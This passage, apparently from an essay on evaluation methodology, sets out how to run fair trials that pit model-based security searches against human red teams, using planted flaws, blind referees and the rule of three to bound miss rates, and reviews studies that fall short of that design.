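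2. **Give everyone the same information.** The modellers and the red team receive the same documents and make the same site visits. The red team may attack anything, whether or not the model includes it.
3. **Keep the attackers independent.** Several human teams and several complete searches work without seeing one another's results, and nobody on a human team helped build the model.
4. **Record the effort.** The count includes the hours that people spend building the model and reviewing its output as well as computing time and the red team's hours.
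5. **Check every find outside the model.** Referees who do not know which side reported a flaw go to the door, test the radio or question the guard.

The planted flaws should be of several kinds, because each kind tests a different part of the search. In the warehouse, they might be these:

| What the outsiders plant | What the result would show |
|---|---|
| A two-minute gap in the patrol timetable | A miss means the search did not reach the flaw |
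| An unguarded switchroom with nothing worth stealing | A miss means the objective misjudged the attack |
| A spare key that hangs in the staff canteen | A miss probably means nobody put the key in the model |
| A door that looks weak on the drawings but has a new lock | A report of this door is a false find |

The referees also need a way to credit real flaws that nobody planted. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) describes a model that appeared to miss 29% of vulnerabilities, but in most of those cases it had found other real vulnerabilities that were not on the scoring list. The list also must not come from one of the competitors. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), Snyk's scanner scores 100% in every category because the scanner's own findings define the right answers.

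Finding every planted flaw is strong evidence only if many were planted. By the rule of three, a search that finds all 60 planted flaws could still miss up to 5% of similar flaws, at 95% confidence. If only four were planted and the search finds them all, the exact formula gives an upper limit of 53%. One plan can't hold 60 convincing planted flaws, so researchers would have to spread them over many plans.

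The best-documented trials on plans fall well short of this design. In the Singaporean study of coastal installations, the human attackers seem to have been the researchers. Prescott and colleagues compared two nuclear-plant simulators, and Millennium Challenge had a human Red team but no software Red team. The Marine Corps tournament limits its human players to the orders available in the simulator. Stricter trials may exist, since armed forces and plant owners keep many results secret.

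Research on software has come closer. Yang and colleagues tested for known flaws, provided equal information, used repaired versions as controls and recorded effort, but they had no human team. Yu and colleagues assigned people at random and gave them equal time, but ran the software by itself only once. Both studies tested finished code or a working network. Researchers could apply the same methods to a retired patrol schedule or security plan, where some of the flaws would be known from years of use.
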